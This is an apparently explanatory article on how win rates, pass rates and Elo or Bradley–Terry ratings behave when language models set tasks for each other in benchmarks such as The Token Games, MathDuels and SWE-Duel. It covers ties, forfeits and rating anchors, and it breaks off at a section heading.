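# Win rates and pass rates when language models are tested against each other

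## Two ways to score models that test each other

In some evaluations, language models test each other instead of taking a fixed exam. One model, the author, writes a task and its own solution. The other, the solver, attempts the task without seeing that solution. A judge, which can be a program, a suite of tests, another language model or a person, decides the outcome. The models then swap roles for the next turn, and a series of turns makes up a duel. Security tests have the same structure, with an attacker in place of the author and a defender in place of the solver.

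Evaluators can score contests between models by win rate or pass rate. A model's win rate is the share of contests it wins against the opponents it faced. Its pass rate is the share of its attempts in one role that meet a stated criterion, such as a correct answer, regardless of the opponent's score. Both can be calculated from the same record of turns, but one can rise while the other falls.

*The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) uses programming puzzles. The author model (called the proposer in the paper) writes a Python function that returns true or false, and a solution is any input that makes it return true. Running the code therefore shows whether an answer is correct. The solver sees the function but not the author's reasoning, and a function can check an answer to a very hard problem without revealing how to find one. Eighteen models played 918 duels of fourteen turns each.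 In *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), nineteen models each wrote thirty mathematics problems and attempted all the problems written by the others. Software compares each answer with the author's. If any solver disagrees with the author, a language model checks whether the problem is well posed and picks the right answer. This step removed 11 of the 570 problems.

### Why evaluators use duels

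Fixed tests become less useful over time. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 widely used text benchmarks, defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the top models apart. On GPQA Diamond, a set of specialist science questions, for example, seven of the eighteen models in the Token Games tournament score between 91.0% and 94.1%. Questions on the open web can also end up in a model's training data, and outsiders who cannot inspect that data cannot tell whether the model is reasoning or recalling an answer. New expert questions are expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, had a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributions, while Henniger and Poesia put the cost of the whole Token Games tournament at about $2,400.

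A duel produces new tasks each time, and the model writing them has a reason to avoid well-known problems, because its opponent may know them too. A stronger model can also write harder tasks than its predecessors did. Xu and colleagues found some evidence of this: 27.6% of the problems from the two newest entrants were too hard for at least one of the three previously best solvers, against 8.0% of the problems from everyone else. Duels only partly protect against memorisation and saturation, though. Some solvers in The Token Games beat puzzles by recognising memorised material. In MathDuels, about 39% of the valid problems were solved by every model, so they could not separate the models. The strongest solver in The Token Games solved 98.9% of the valid puzzles it faced, which leaves almost no room for a better solver to score higher on that measure.

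Both benchmarks cite a 1535 contest between the Italian mathematicians Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior as a precedent. Each left thirty problems with a notary, and whoever solved more of the other's problems would win. According to MacTutor, a history-of-mathematics archive, Tartaglia said that he solved all thirty of Fior's problems and that Fior solved none of his. Friedrich Katscher describes Fior's problems as equations of a single type.

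The earlier and best-known use of win rates is in human-preference arenas, especially Chatbot Arena, an online platform where people write prompts, compare two models' responses and vote for the better one, so no model sets a task for another. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) uses 244,978 Chatbot Arena match-ups among 57 models.

### One duel, scored both ways

In an invented duel, models A and B play ten turns. In each turn, one model (the author) writes a task and the other (the solver) tries to solve it. A task is valid if it is sound and comes with a correct solution. The author scores a point if the task is valid and the solver fails, and the solver scores a point if the task is invalid. If the task is valid and the solver solves it, the turn is a tie. The Token Games uses this rule, but other benchmarks use different ones.

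| Turn | Author | Solver | Task | Solver's answer | Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | valid | correct | tie |
| 2 | B | A | valid | correct | tie |
| 3 | A | B | valid | wrong | A |
| 4 | B | A | invalid | none needed | A |
| 5 | A | B | valid | correct | tie |
| 6 | B | A | valid | correct | tie |
| 7 | A | B | valid | wrong | A |
| 8 | B | A | invalid | none needed | A |
| 9 | A | B | invalid | none needed | B |
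| 10 | B | A | valid | wrong | B |

A wins the duel by four points to two, with four ties. If each of the ten turns counts as a contest and each tie as half a win, A's win rate is 60%. Dropping the ties raises it to 67%, and counting only outright wins lowers it to 40%, so a win rate is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted.

Pass rates are calculated from the middle columns of the table instead of the last one. Three pass rates are common in this kind of evaluation. The solve rate is the share of valid tasks that the solver solves. The validity rate is the share of an author's tasks that are valid, and the stump rate is the share of all an author's tasks that are valid but not solved by the opponent.

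| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate, ties as half | (4 + 2) / 10 = 60% | (2 + 2) / 10 = 40% |
| Solve rate | 2 / 3 = 67% | 2 / 4 = 50% |
| Validity rate | 4 / 5 = 80% | 3 / 5 = 60% |
| Stump rate | 2 / 5 = 40% | 1 / 5 = 20% |

Two of A's four points came from turns 4 and 8, when A had nothing to do because B had submitted broken tasks. Those turns raise A's win rate but don't affect its solve rate. If B had written sound tasks in both turns and A had solved them, A's solve rate would have risen from 67% to 80%. But the two points would have become ties, so the duel would have ended two all and A's win rate would have fallen from 60% to 50%.

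### Norm-referenced and criterion-referenced scores

The American psychologist Robert Glaser drew this distinction in educational testing in 1963. He wrote that criterion-referenced measures depend on "an absolute standard of quality" and norm-referenced measures on "a relative standard" (quoted in Fulcher and Svalberg, 2013, *Limited aspects of reality*). The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* has more recent definitions. A norm-referenced interpretation compares a performance with the distribution of performances in a specified reference population. A criterion-referenced interpretation relates the performance to a defined domain of knowledge or skill.

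James Popham, who helped to develop the idea, illustrates it with a spelling test in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an article for teachers. The test samples a list of 250 difficult words, and a student spells 90% of the sample correctly. The criterion-referenced interpretation is that the student has mastered about 90% of the list. A norm-referenced interpretation of the same answers might put the student at the 30th, 78th or 98th percentile, depending on how well the comparison group spells. Popham insists that the labels apply only to interpretations, never to tests. The duel between A and B supports this, since both kinds of score came from one table.

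A win rate is norm-referenced, and its reference population is the opponent pool, meaning the models a model played and the share of contests against each. A win rate depends more on the comparison group than a pupil's percentile on a spelling test does, because opponents in a duel write the tasks as well as compete on them.

Pass rates are criterion-referenced, but some depend on the opponent more than others. The validity rate comes closest to Glaser's idea, because whether A's task is sound does not depend on B's skill at solving it. A's solve rate has a fixed criterion, a correct answer, but B picked the tasks. The stump rate is a hybrid because it depends partly on the author writing a valid task and partly on the opponent being too weak to solve it.

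Glaser arrived at the distinction through a problem much like benchmark saturation. According to the ASCD article, he favoured a method of step-by-step instruction that worked so well that nearly every student scored near the top. The scores no longer allowed meaningful comparisons between students, but they still showed that the students had learned the material. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* similarly allows that a saturated benchmark's task can be regarded as solved if the benchmark was valid to begin with. Saturation thus makes a test useless for comparing models (the norm-referenced reading), but the test may still show what they can do (the criterion-referenced reading). Testing models against each other restores the ranking, but the winner's score doesn't necessarily describe what the winner can do.

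Glaser used "criterion" to mean actual performance in a domain. Many people take it to mean a pass mark, which Fulcher and Svalberg call a corruption of his term. If an evaluator requires a model to reach a solve rate of 90% before anyone relies on it for some job, that threshold is a cut score. Choosing it is a separate decision from defining the tasks and what counts as solving them.

"Absolute" here means performance on a stated set of tasks under a stated criterion, not ability in general. Tartaglia's thirty out of thirty was a perfect solve rate on one type of cubic equation. The choice of tasks can change a solve rate a great deal. Xu and colleagues had their four strongest author models write problems in two ways. The error rate was 5.1% over 432 attempts when the models wrote each problem from a single direct request, and 25.0% when they first planned the problem and then rewrote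 it to be harder. The solver's settings matter too. In The Token Games, GPT-5.5 solved 97.6% of valid puzzles at its highest reasoning setting and 89.3% at a low one.

Even with the tasks and settings fixed, the criterion may measure something other than the intended skill. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its results on fourteen benchmarks with those of HELM, a public evaluation suite from Stanford University. The three models common to both ranked differently on four of the benchmarks. Three models are few for comparing rankings, but an inspection of the outputs indicated that the scores on those four benchmarks tracked whether a model kept to the required answer format. Duels have the same weakness. In The Token Games, an answer that crashes or runs out of time counts as wrong, so a model must supply an input that makes the function return true in that particular test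 environment, which takes slightly more than knowing the solution.

### Log-odds, Bradley–Terry and Elo

When many models face many opponents, evaluators usually convert wins into ratings. Percentages are awkward for this because a gain of ten points is harder at some win rates than at others. A rise from 50% to 60% takes a model's odds of winning from 1 to 1.5, while a rise from 89% to 99% takes them from about 8 to 99. Statisticians therefore use the log-odds, or logit, which for a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The logit is negative below 50%, 0 at 50%, about 0.41 at 60% and about 4.6 at 99%.

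The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each player a single strength s and assumes that the log-odds of one beating another equal the difference between their strengths:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = s_A − s_B

Here p is the probability that A beats B. A computer searches for the strengths that make the observed results most probable, usually counting each tie as half a win for each side. Xu and colleagues apply the same equation with a problem in place of the second player, so the log-odds of a correct answer equal the solver's ability minus the problem's difficulty. This form is called the Rasch model.

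An Elo rating is a Bradley–Terry strength in larger units. One unit of log-odds equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points, which gives

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

where E_A and E_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of about 64%, counting a tie as half a win. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or about 91%. Model A's 60% in the invented duel would be worth about 70 points if those ten turns were the only evidence. Only differences enter the formula, so each benchmark pins one model to an arbitrary figure: Henniger and Poesia used 1000 and the MathDuels team 1500.

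Differences on this scale add up. If A is rated 100 points above B, and B is rated 300 above C, A's predicted score against C is 91%, even if the two have never been tested against each other. Ratings are attractive because they allow such predictions, but the predictions rest on a strong assumption that no model does unusually well or badly against particular opponents.

Chess organisations, as Daynauth and colleagues describe it, adjust a player's Elo rating after every game by a constant times the difference between the actual and expected results, so the order of the games affects the final rating. The Token Games uses the Elo scale but fits all the results at once, so their order doesn't matter.

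A rating such as Bradley–Terry is still a norm-referenced score. When all the models meet each other about equally often, it ranks them in much the same order as the plain win rate does. Daynauth and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between Bradley–Terry ratings and win rates in a set of 2,858 match-ups spread evenly over eleven models. The correlation was 0.91 on Chatbot Arena, where some models had 954 match-ups and others as many as 30,416.

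## How the scoring rule turns outcomes into a win rate

A Bradley–Terry or Elo fit starts from a list of wins, losses and ties, so the evaluator first has to decide what counts as a win. Benchmarks in which models test each other differ most in how they score a broken task supplied by the author and a sound task that the solver solves.

### What counts as a win in four benchmarks

The Token Games scores each turn the same way as the invented duel in the previous section. The solver gets a point if the puzzle is invalid, the author gets a point if the puzzle is valid but unsolved, and a solved puzzle is a tie. A program runs the author's solution first, and if that solution fails, the turn ends before the solver attempts the puzzle. The model with more points after fourteen turns wins the duel, and the duel is a draw if they have equal points. Both models see the earlier puzzles and their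 results, so an author can adjust the difficulty of its next puzzle.

Henniger and Poesia report the outcomes of all 12,852 turns. Solvers succeeded in 55.6% of them, so more than half the turns were ties. Solvers failed in 16.3%, and in the remaining 28.2% the puzzle author's own solution was wrong. Of the points scored, 63% went to solvers that had done nothing, because the author's solution was wrong.

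In MathDuels, every model attempts all the other models' problems instead of playing matches in pairs. Xu and colleagues start from a grid of right and wrong answers, with one row per solver and one column per problem. It holds 10,062 marks, from eighteen solvers on each of 559 valid problems. The scoring excludes problems that the checking model finds ill-posed. If a problem is sound but the author model's answer is wrong, the problem stays in with the correct answer. The author model still gets credit for it, but no more than for an average problem that it answered correctly.

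Xu and colleagues use the grid to estimate a rating for each solver and a difficulty for each problem. A model's author rating is the average difficulty of its problems, and its overall score is the mean of its solver and author ratings. This equal weighting, which is also a scoring rule, puts Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 1919 and GPT-5.4 second with 1870, although GPT-5.4 has the higher solver rating (2268 against 2214). GPT-5.4 would come first if the solver rating made up more than about 74% of the score.

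*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, a protocol for questions too hard for people to check in full. It has no answer key. An answer counts as correct unless another model points out a specific flaw in it and the judges agree.

Each question must first pass a review, in which the author model submits it with its own answer and all the other models look for faults in both. One upheld criticism is enough to reject the question, and the author has up to five attempts to write one that passes. The solver then answers or gives up, and giving up is a win for the author. If the solver answers, the author can accept the answer, which makes the solver the winner, or submit a critique. A critique can claim that the answer contains an error or that it leaves out too much for anyone to check it with reasonable effort.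 The two models may debate for up to five turns each, and then the six uninvolved models vote. A unanimous verdict stands, and human experts settle the other disputes. The author wins if the judges uphold the critique, and the solver wins if they reject it. If the judges find at any stage that the question itself is ill-posed, no result on that question counts.

Eight models each wrote one question on each of 44 mathematical topics, which gave 2,464 pairings of a question with a solver. Of these, 1,897 passed the gate. Solvers won 1,226 (64.6%) and authors won the other 671. In 1,201 of the solvers' wins, the author accepted the answer without objecting.

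In *SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the author model adds a feature with a hidden bug to a real software project. The solver model wins the turn only if its revised code passes the project's existing tests, the tests for the feature and a sealed set of tests for the bug. Otherwise the author model wins, so there are no ties. The software never uses a language model as the judge.

| Outcome of a turn | The Token Games | MathDuels | Critique-Resilient Benchmarking | SWE-Duel |
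|---|---|---|---|---|
| No valid task | solver's point | no score | no score | solver's point |
| Valid task, solver succeeds | tie | right answer | solver's win | solver's point |
| Valid task, solver fails | author's point | wrong answer | author's win | author's point |

The benchmarks define a valid task slightly differently. If a problem is sound but its author's answer is wrong, The Token Games counts the problem as invalid, while MathDuels corrects the answer and keeps the problem.

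### The expected margin in a duel

Under the Token Games rule, model A's expected lead over model B across two turns, one with each model as the author, depends on four pass rates. Two are the models' validity rates, vA and vB. The other two are sB, the share of A's valid puzzles that B solves, and sA, the share of B's valid puzzles that A solves.

When A is the author, A scores if its puzzle is valid and B fails, which has probability vA(1 − sB). B scores if the puzzle is invalid, which has probability 1 − vA. When B is the author, B scores with probability vB(1 − sA) and A scores with probability 1 − vB. Adding up each model's points over the two turns gives

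A's expected points = vA(1 − sB) + (1 − vB)

B's expected points = vB(1 − sA) + (1 − vA)

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

A's expected margin = vA(2 − sB) − vB(2 − sA)

We can check this against the invented ten-turn duel in the previous section, where vA was 4/5, sB was 2/4, vB was 3/5 and sA was 2/3. The margin is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 points for each pair of turns, or 2 points over five pairs, which matches the score of four to two.

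Suppose both models solve 80% of each other's valid puzzles, but A's validity rate is 0.9 and B's is 0.7. A's expected score is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.48 points, and B's is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.24. A's expected score is twice B's, although the two models solve puzzles equally well.

B cannot make up the difference by solving better. Even if B solved every valid puzzle that A wrote, A would still lead by 0.9 × 1 − 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.06. Replacing a broken puzzle with a valid one saves the author a point and gives it a chance to win another, so each extra valid puzzle is worth 2 − sB points to A, which is at least 1. Each extra puzzle solved saves only one point. In this example, raising A's validity rate by ten percentage points adds 0.12 to its margin, while raising its solve rate by ten percentage points adds 0.07.

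The effect is large in the real tournament. GPT-5.5 at its low reasoning setting solved 89.3% of the valid puzzles it faced, and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 69.5%. But only 34% of the puzzles that GPT-5.5 wrote at that setting were valid, compared with 97% of Haiku's. Calculated from the counts that Henniger and Poesia publish, GPT-5.5's totals at that setting were 287 points scored and 527 conceded, while Haiku's were 189 and 187. GPT-5.5 at the low setting has an Elo rating of 739, below Haiku's 1000, despite its much higher solve rate.

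The margin formula also shows when a difficult puzzle is worth the risk. An author's expected gain from its own turn is v(1 − s) − (1 − v), or v(2 − s) − 1, where v is its validity rate and s is the opponent's solve rate on valid puzzles. A puzzle that is certain to be valid and solved has an expected gain of zero, so harder puzzles are a better choice only if their expected gain is positive. If the opponent solves 80% of the valid ones, the author needs a validity rate above 83% (1 divided by 1.2). If the opponent solves 50%, a validity rate above 67% is enough.

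Ten of the eighteen models in the tournament lost more points through invalid puzzles than they won by stumping their opponents. All ten would have had a better points margin if they had written only trivial puzzles and tied every turn as author. Haiku came close to this, since its opponents solved 678 of its 714 puzzles. A model can therefore do fairly well under this rule without showing that it can write a hard puzzle.

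### From points to duels

The Token Games ratings use the results of whole duels, so a win by one point counts as much as a win by seven, which changes the win rate again. In the example with validity rates of 0.9 and 0.7, A scores an average of 0.48 points in two turns, B scores 0.24, and the other 1.28 turns are ties. If each turn counts as a separate contest and each tie as half a win, A's win rate is (0.48 + 0.64) / 2 = 56%.

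If each fourteen-turn duel counts as one contest, and the turns are independent with fixed rates, A wins 71% of duels, draws 13% and loses 16%. Its win rate is then 77%. In duels of 28 turns it would be about 86%, because luck matters less in a longer duel. With no change in either model's ability, A's Elo lead over B is about 42 points if the evaluator rates turns, 214 if it rates fourteen-turn duels and just over 300 if it rates 28-turn duels. The turns are only approximately independent, since both models see the history of the duel, but the expected margin does not depend on independence.

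Comparing rating gaps between benchmarks is risky even when both use the Elo scale, because a 200-point gap between two models might reflect a small advantage per turn in long duels or a large one in short duels.

### How the treatment of ties can reverse a ranking

Ties raise a separate problem, which is easiest to see when two models answer the same prompt. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, describe three models and two prompts. Each prompt has one good answer and one bad one, and each model chooses between them at random with fixed probabilities. A model wins a comparison only if it gives the good answer and its opponent gives the bad one. If both answers are good or both are bad, the models tie and neither gets a win.

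| Model | Good answer, prompt 1 | Good answer, prompt 2 | Accuracy | Win rate, ties earn nothing | Win rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.1545 | 0.50375 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.690 | 0.15675 | 0.49625 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.695 | 0.16225 | 0.50000 |

When ties earn nothing, the most accurate model comes last and the least accurate comes second. Against model 2, model 1 wins on prompt 1 with probability 0.40 × 0.52 = 0.208 and on prompt 2 with probability 1.00 × 0.10 = 0.100, for an average of 0.154. The same calculation against model 3 gives 0.155, so model 1's win rate is the mean of the two, 0.1545.

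Model 1 comes last because it is strongest on the easier prompt. It always answers prompt 2 correctly, but its opponents also do so about nine times in ten, so most of its correct answers end in ties. The opponents fail prompt 1 about half the time, so an extra correct answer on that prompt is much more likely to produce a win. Scoring only outright wins gives more weight to prompts that the opponents often get wrong.

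Counting a tie as half a win removes this distortion. Let model i give the good answer to a prompt with probability pi and model j with probability pj. If the two models answer independently, model i wins outright with probability pi(1 − pj). They tie if both are right, with probability pi·pj, or both are wrong, with probability (1 − pi)(1 − pj). Model i's win rate is therefore

pi(1 − pj) + ½[pi·pj + (1 − pi)(1 − pj)]

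The bracket multiplies out to 1 − pi − pj + 2pi·pj. Half of that, added to pi − pi·pj, leaves

1/2 + (pi − pj)/2

Because the products cancel, averaging over prompts replaces pi and pj with the two models' accuracies. The more accurate model therefore always has a win rate above 50%.

The order also holds for any number of models, provided that every pair meets equally often on the same prompts. With n models, let ai be the accuracy of model i and T the sum of all n accuracies. The average accuracy of model i's opponents is (T − ai)/(n − 1), and substituting this for pj gives a win rate of

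1/2 + (n·ai − T) / (2(n − 1))

Since n and T are the same for every model, higher accuracy always means a higher win rate. In the example, model 1 comes first with 50.375%, model 3 second with 50% and model 2 last with 49.625%.

Dropping the ties also produces the right order in this example, but does not guarantee it in general. A model that ties nearly all its contests can win a high share of the few that remain, even if its lead in accuracy is tiny.

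The half-win result holds whether or not the models answer independently. If a good answer is marked 1 and a bad one 0, model i's score on any prompt is 1/2 plus half of its mark minus its opponent's, so its average score depends only on how often each model is right. The rate of outright wins also depends on whether the models tend to be right on the same occasions. Corvelo Benz and colleagues recalculate their example with the models using the same random numbers to choose their answers. No model's accuracy changes, but the rates of outright wins become 0.0525, 0.0225 and 0.03, which puts model 1 first.

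A similar effect appeared with real models. GPT-4o compared answers from six versions of Meta's Llama models to 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena users, and it could declare a tie. With independent random numbers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a compressed copy of it had average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%, too close to separate statistically. With shared random numbers, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original ranked alone at the top. Ties between these two models rose by 24%. GPT-4o expressed preferences instead of marking answers right or wrong, so there is no ranking by accuracy to compare these results with. They do show that a ranking based on outright wins can depend on whether the models shared random numbers when generating their answers.

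The proof also requires both models to attempt the same task, but in The Token Games, one model writes the puzzle and the other solves it. Counting tied turns as half a win gives A a win rate of 1/2 plus a quarter of its margin over two turns. That margin depends on validity rates as well as solve rates, so the win rate does not measure solving alone. SWE-Duel avoids the question of how to count tied turns because it has none, although a whole match can still be drawn.

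### Forfeits

A forfeit is a turn in which the author fails to supply a valid task and the solver scores without attempting one. In one Token Games turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro set a puzzle based on an equation that Pierre de Fermat posed in 1657. It recalled the theory correctly but made a mistake multiplying large numbers, so its own solution failed and GPT-5.5 received the point.

Henniger and Poesia publish two measures for solvers, which treat forfeits differently. One is the solve rate, which leaves them out. The other, the solver win rate, covers all the model's turns as solver and counts a forfeit as a success. Both count a solved puzzle as a success, even though it is only a tie in the duel. GPT-4o was the solver in 714 turns. It solved 127 puzzles, failed on 484 and received 103 forfeits, so

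Solve rate = 127 / (127 + 484) = 20.8%

Solver win rate = (127 + 103) / 714 = 32.2%

The forfeits raised GPT-4o's score by more than half, even though it solved no extra puzzles. If v is the share of opponents' puzzles that are valid and s is the solve rate, the solver win rate is vs + (1 − v), or equivalently s + (1 − v)(1 − s). The second term is the amount forfeits add, which is largest for weak solvers because a forfeit replaces a puzzle they would probably have failed. GPT-5.4 received 259 forfeits, compared with 103 for GPT-4o, but they raised its score only from 98.9% to 99.3%.

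This affects the models' scores more than their order. Only two pairs of neighbours among the eighteen models swap places between the two measures. But the 32.2% is badly misleading as a measure of how often GPT-4o can solve a puzzle.

SWE-Duel also has forfeits. An author has up to five attempts to fill each task slot, and a slot that stays empty counts as a win for every opponent that would have faced the task. Minn and colleagues keep these automatic wins because they consider creating a valid task part of the ability they are measuring. As a solver, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex coding tool has a win rate of 98.7% including automatic wins, and it repaired 98.3% of the bugs it reviewed. The gap is small for the same reason as GPT-5.4's.

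Marro and colleagues drop invalid questions instead. They argue that a defective question has no meaningful difficulty, so a result on it would distort the estimates of how strong the models are. But this means a model can write many invalid questions without lowering its estimated strength as an author. GPT-3.5 produced a valid question on only 8 of the 44 topics, even with five attempts at each, and the other 36 topics do not count against it. If all 567 dropped pairings had counted as wins for the solver, the solvers' share of wins would have been 72.8% instead of 64.6%.

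The table shows how much the choice of rule affects the results for the same two models. It uses the earlier example, in which both models solve 80% of valid tasks and the validity rates are 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B. The results are expected values over two turns, one with each model as the author, and ties count as half a win.

| Rule | A's points | B's points | Ties | Dropped turns | A's win rate |
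|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Token Games | 0.48 | 0.24 | 1.28 | 0 | 56% |
| SWE-Duel | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 | 52% |
| Critique-Resilient Benchmarking | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.40 | 46% |

Dropping the invalid tasks puts A behind, although it solves as well as B and writes more valid tasks. Solvers win most turns on valid tasks, and B is the solver on more of them because 90% of A's tasks are valid, compared with 70% of B's. Marro and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating each model's strength as an author and as a solver separately instead of pooling the two roles in one win rate.

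## Why a relative score does not fix a level

Estimating a model's strength separately as an author and as a solver stops its performance in one role from distorting the estimate for the other, but both estimates are still relative. Contest results determine only how far apart the models are, so more contests of the same kind would not establish how good any of them is.

### Adding a constant to every strength

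Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that A beats B equal s_A − s_B. If an evaluator adds the same constant c to every model's strength, the log-odds become

(s_A + c) − (s_B + c) = s_A − s_B

so the probability of a win stays the same. The constant cancels for every pair, which means that the old and new strengths make identical predictions about every contest. Both sets therefore fit any record of results equally well, and no number of results can favour one over the other. Strengths of 1 and 0 give A a 73% chance of winning, and so do strengths of 101 and 100.

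A model with two roles has the same gap in it. In the version that Marro and colleagues use, the log-odds that a solver wins equal

β − α − δ

where β is the solver's strength, α is the author's strength and δ is an adjustment for the individual question. The sum α + δ is the question's difficulty. Adding c to every β and every α changes nothing, because the two additions cancel. A solver of strength 2 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 1, and a solver of strength 7 has the same chance on a question of difficulty 6.

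Adding c to the solvers' strengths alone would change the predictions, so the results show how strong the solvers are compared with the tasks. But the predictions would stay the same if the solvers were all much stronger and the tasks harder by the same amount, or if the solvers were much weaker and the tasks correspondingly easier. Marro and colleagues fix the level by requiring the solvers' strengths to add up to zero, a convention that no result could confirm or refute.

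### Equal models with very different solve rates

In two hypothetical pairs of models, each model plays only its partner, the partners are equally good, and every task they write is valid. The models in the first pair solve 95% of each other's tasks, while those in the second pair solve 20%.

| | Each model in pair 1 | Each model in pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Solve rate | 95% | 20% |
| Stump rate | 5% | 80% |
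| Win rate, Token Games rule, ties as half | 50% | 50% |
| Win rate, SWE-Duel rule | 50% | 50% |
| Elo lead over its partner | 0 | 0 |

All four models have a 50% win rate. The scoring rule makes no difference, because partners with the same pass rates have the same expected score under any rule that treats them alike. Someone who saw only the win rates could not tell a pair that solves nearly everything from a pair that fails four times out of five.

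The two pairs have different solve rates, but the rates don't show which pair is better at solving. A 95% solve rate means the first pair's solving ability is about 2.9 log-odds units above the difficulty of its tasks, and a 20% rate means the second pair's is about 1.4 units below. The first pair could be excellent solvers that write hard tasks or mediocre solvers that write very easy ones. To find out which pair is better, an evaluator would have to give both pairs the same tasks or have them play each other.

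### When every model improves

The same cancellation hides progress. If every model's solving ability rises by one unit from one year to the next, and the tasks they write become one unit harder, all the ratings and solve rates stay the same. A model that used to solve 80% of its opponents' tasks now solves 80% of a harder set. If the models become better only at solving, the solve rates rise, but two equally good models still have a 50% win rate against each other.

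Ratings can record progress if some old models stay in the pool unchanged. Chatbot Arena has many such models, because developers publish dated versions and leave them unaltered. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied the platform's votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They estimate that the average model at the end would score about 78% against the average model at the start, a lead of about 220 Elo points. If the platform had retired all its models at once and replaced each with a model exactly 220 points stronger, the new results would have looked like the old ones. The improvement would have shown up only in contests between old and new models.

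### The size of a rating gap

The size of a rating gap depends partly on choices that have nothing to do with the models, although the gap seems more informative than a single rating because the constant added to every rating cancels out.

One of them is the unit. If an evaluator defined odds of 10 to 1 as a gap of 200 points instead of 400, every gap would halve but the predictions would stay the same.

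The length of a match matters more, and its effect is easiest to see without the ties of the previous section's example. Suppose that A wins 60% of decisive turns against B, meaning turns that do not end in a tie. If each turn counts as a contest, A's odds are 1.5 to 1 and its lead is 400 × log10(1.5), or about 70 points. Now suppose that fifteen decisive turns make up a match and the winner is whichever model takes at least eight. If the turns are independent, A's chance of winning the match is the sum, for k from 8 to 15, of

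C(15, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(15−k)

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose which k turns A wins. The sum is 78.7%, which means odds of about 3.7 to 1 and a lead of 227 points. A match of five turns would give 133. There is no upper limit, since any advantage above 50% becomes a near-certain win if the match is long enough.

Real turns are often not independent, and arithmetic that assumes they are can be badly wrong. In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), eight models wrote programs that competed in six games, including poker and a tank battle. A tournament lasts fifteen rounds, and both models can revise their programs before each round. The model that wins more rounds wins the tournament, and the Elo ratings come from tournament results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds. If rounds were independent and its advantage were the same against every opponent, it would have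 won about 96% of its tournaments, but it won only 69.9%.

Rounds in a CodeClash tournament tend to go the same way because each model keeps its program from one round to the next, so a bad design can lose many times in a row. After a single loss, even Claude Sonnet 4.5 won the next round less than a third of the time. Fifteen of these rounds contain far less independent evidence than fifteen unrelated puzzles would, so adding rounds widens the gaps between ratings less than adding unrelated puzzles would.

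### What an anchor fixes

The results determine only the differences between ratings, so the evaluator fixes one model's rating in advance. That model is called the anchor. Henniger and Poesia chose Claude Haiku 4.5 because its name comes first in alphabetical order. With Haiku at 1000, GPT-5.4 has 1746 points and GPT-4o has 135. If GPT-4o were the anchor at 1000 instead, GPT-5.4 would have 2611 and Haiku 1865. GPT-5.4 would still lead Haiku by 746 points, and every prediction would be the same.

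An anchor of this kind is only a label, but it affects the error margins. Haiku's published margin is zero because its rating is fixed at 1000, and any other model's margin is the uncertainty in its distance from Haiku. An anchor far from the other models can make all their ratings look less certain. For this reason, *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) gives 1000 points to one of its own models, which is in the middle of the models compared. This keeps the margins for the paper's own models at about 30 to 39 points either way.

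Some systems fix the average instead. In *ArtifactArena* (2026), which rates models by the things they build, the mean rating in every fit is exactly 1000. CodeClash's eight ratings average 1200. An average works poorly as a fixed point if new models keep being added. If a ninth model joined CodeClash with a strength worth 1600 points on the present scale, the average would rise to 1244, and every rating would have to drop by 44 points to bring it back to 1200, even though the original eight models had not become any worse.

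Comparing ratings from two separate sets of results requires a link between the sets as well as a fixed reference point in each. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fits ratings separately for each evaluator and each set of contestants, with one reference rating set to zero in each fit. The paper warns that ratings from different fits cannot simply be subtracted. Using the same unchanged model as the reference in both fits would align their zero points, but a change in opponents could still affect the comparison.

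#### "Absolute" strength in CodeClash

The Elo ratings that Yang and colleagues calculate compare models with each other and do not fix a level of ability, although an appendix describes them as quantifying "absolute model strengths". The probability of a win depends on the difference between two strengths, so, as the researchers note, adding a constant to all of them leaves the fit unchanged. They make the strengths add up to zero and then add 1200 to each, following a convention from chess. By "absolute" they may mean that each model gets one overall number instead of a separate win rate against each opponent. In the main text they write "overall strength", which fits the calculation better.

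CodeClash also has tests that use an outside reference. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won no rounds against a program written by an expert human, even though it has the highest rating of the eight models, at 1389. The rating could not have predicted this because it was calculated from contests in which no human took part.

A second test replaces the model opponents with a ladder of fixed programs written by humans. The ladder for a game called Core War has 264 programs, and a model moves on to the next one only after beating the current one. No model finished the ladder. In the contests between models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5 at Core War by 442 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 93%. On the ladder, the two models' best results from five runs each were only four places apart. Luck affects a best-of-five result, but a large lead over another model need not mean a large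 lead against fixed opponents.

#### Opponents with known ratings

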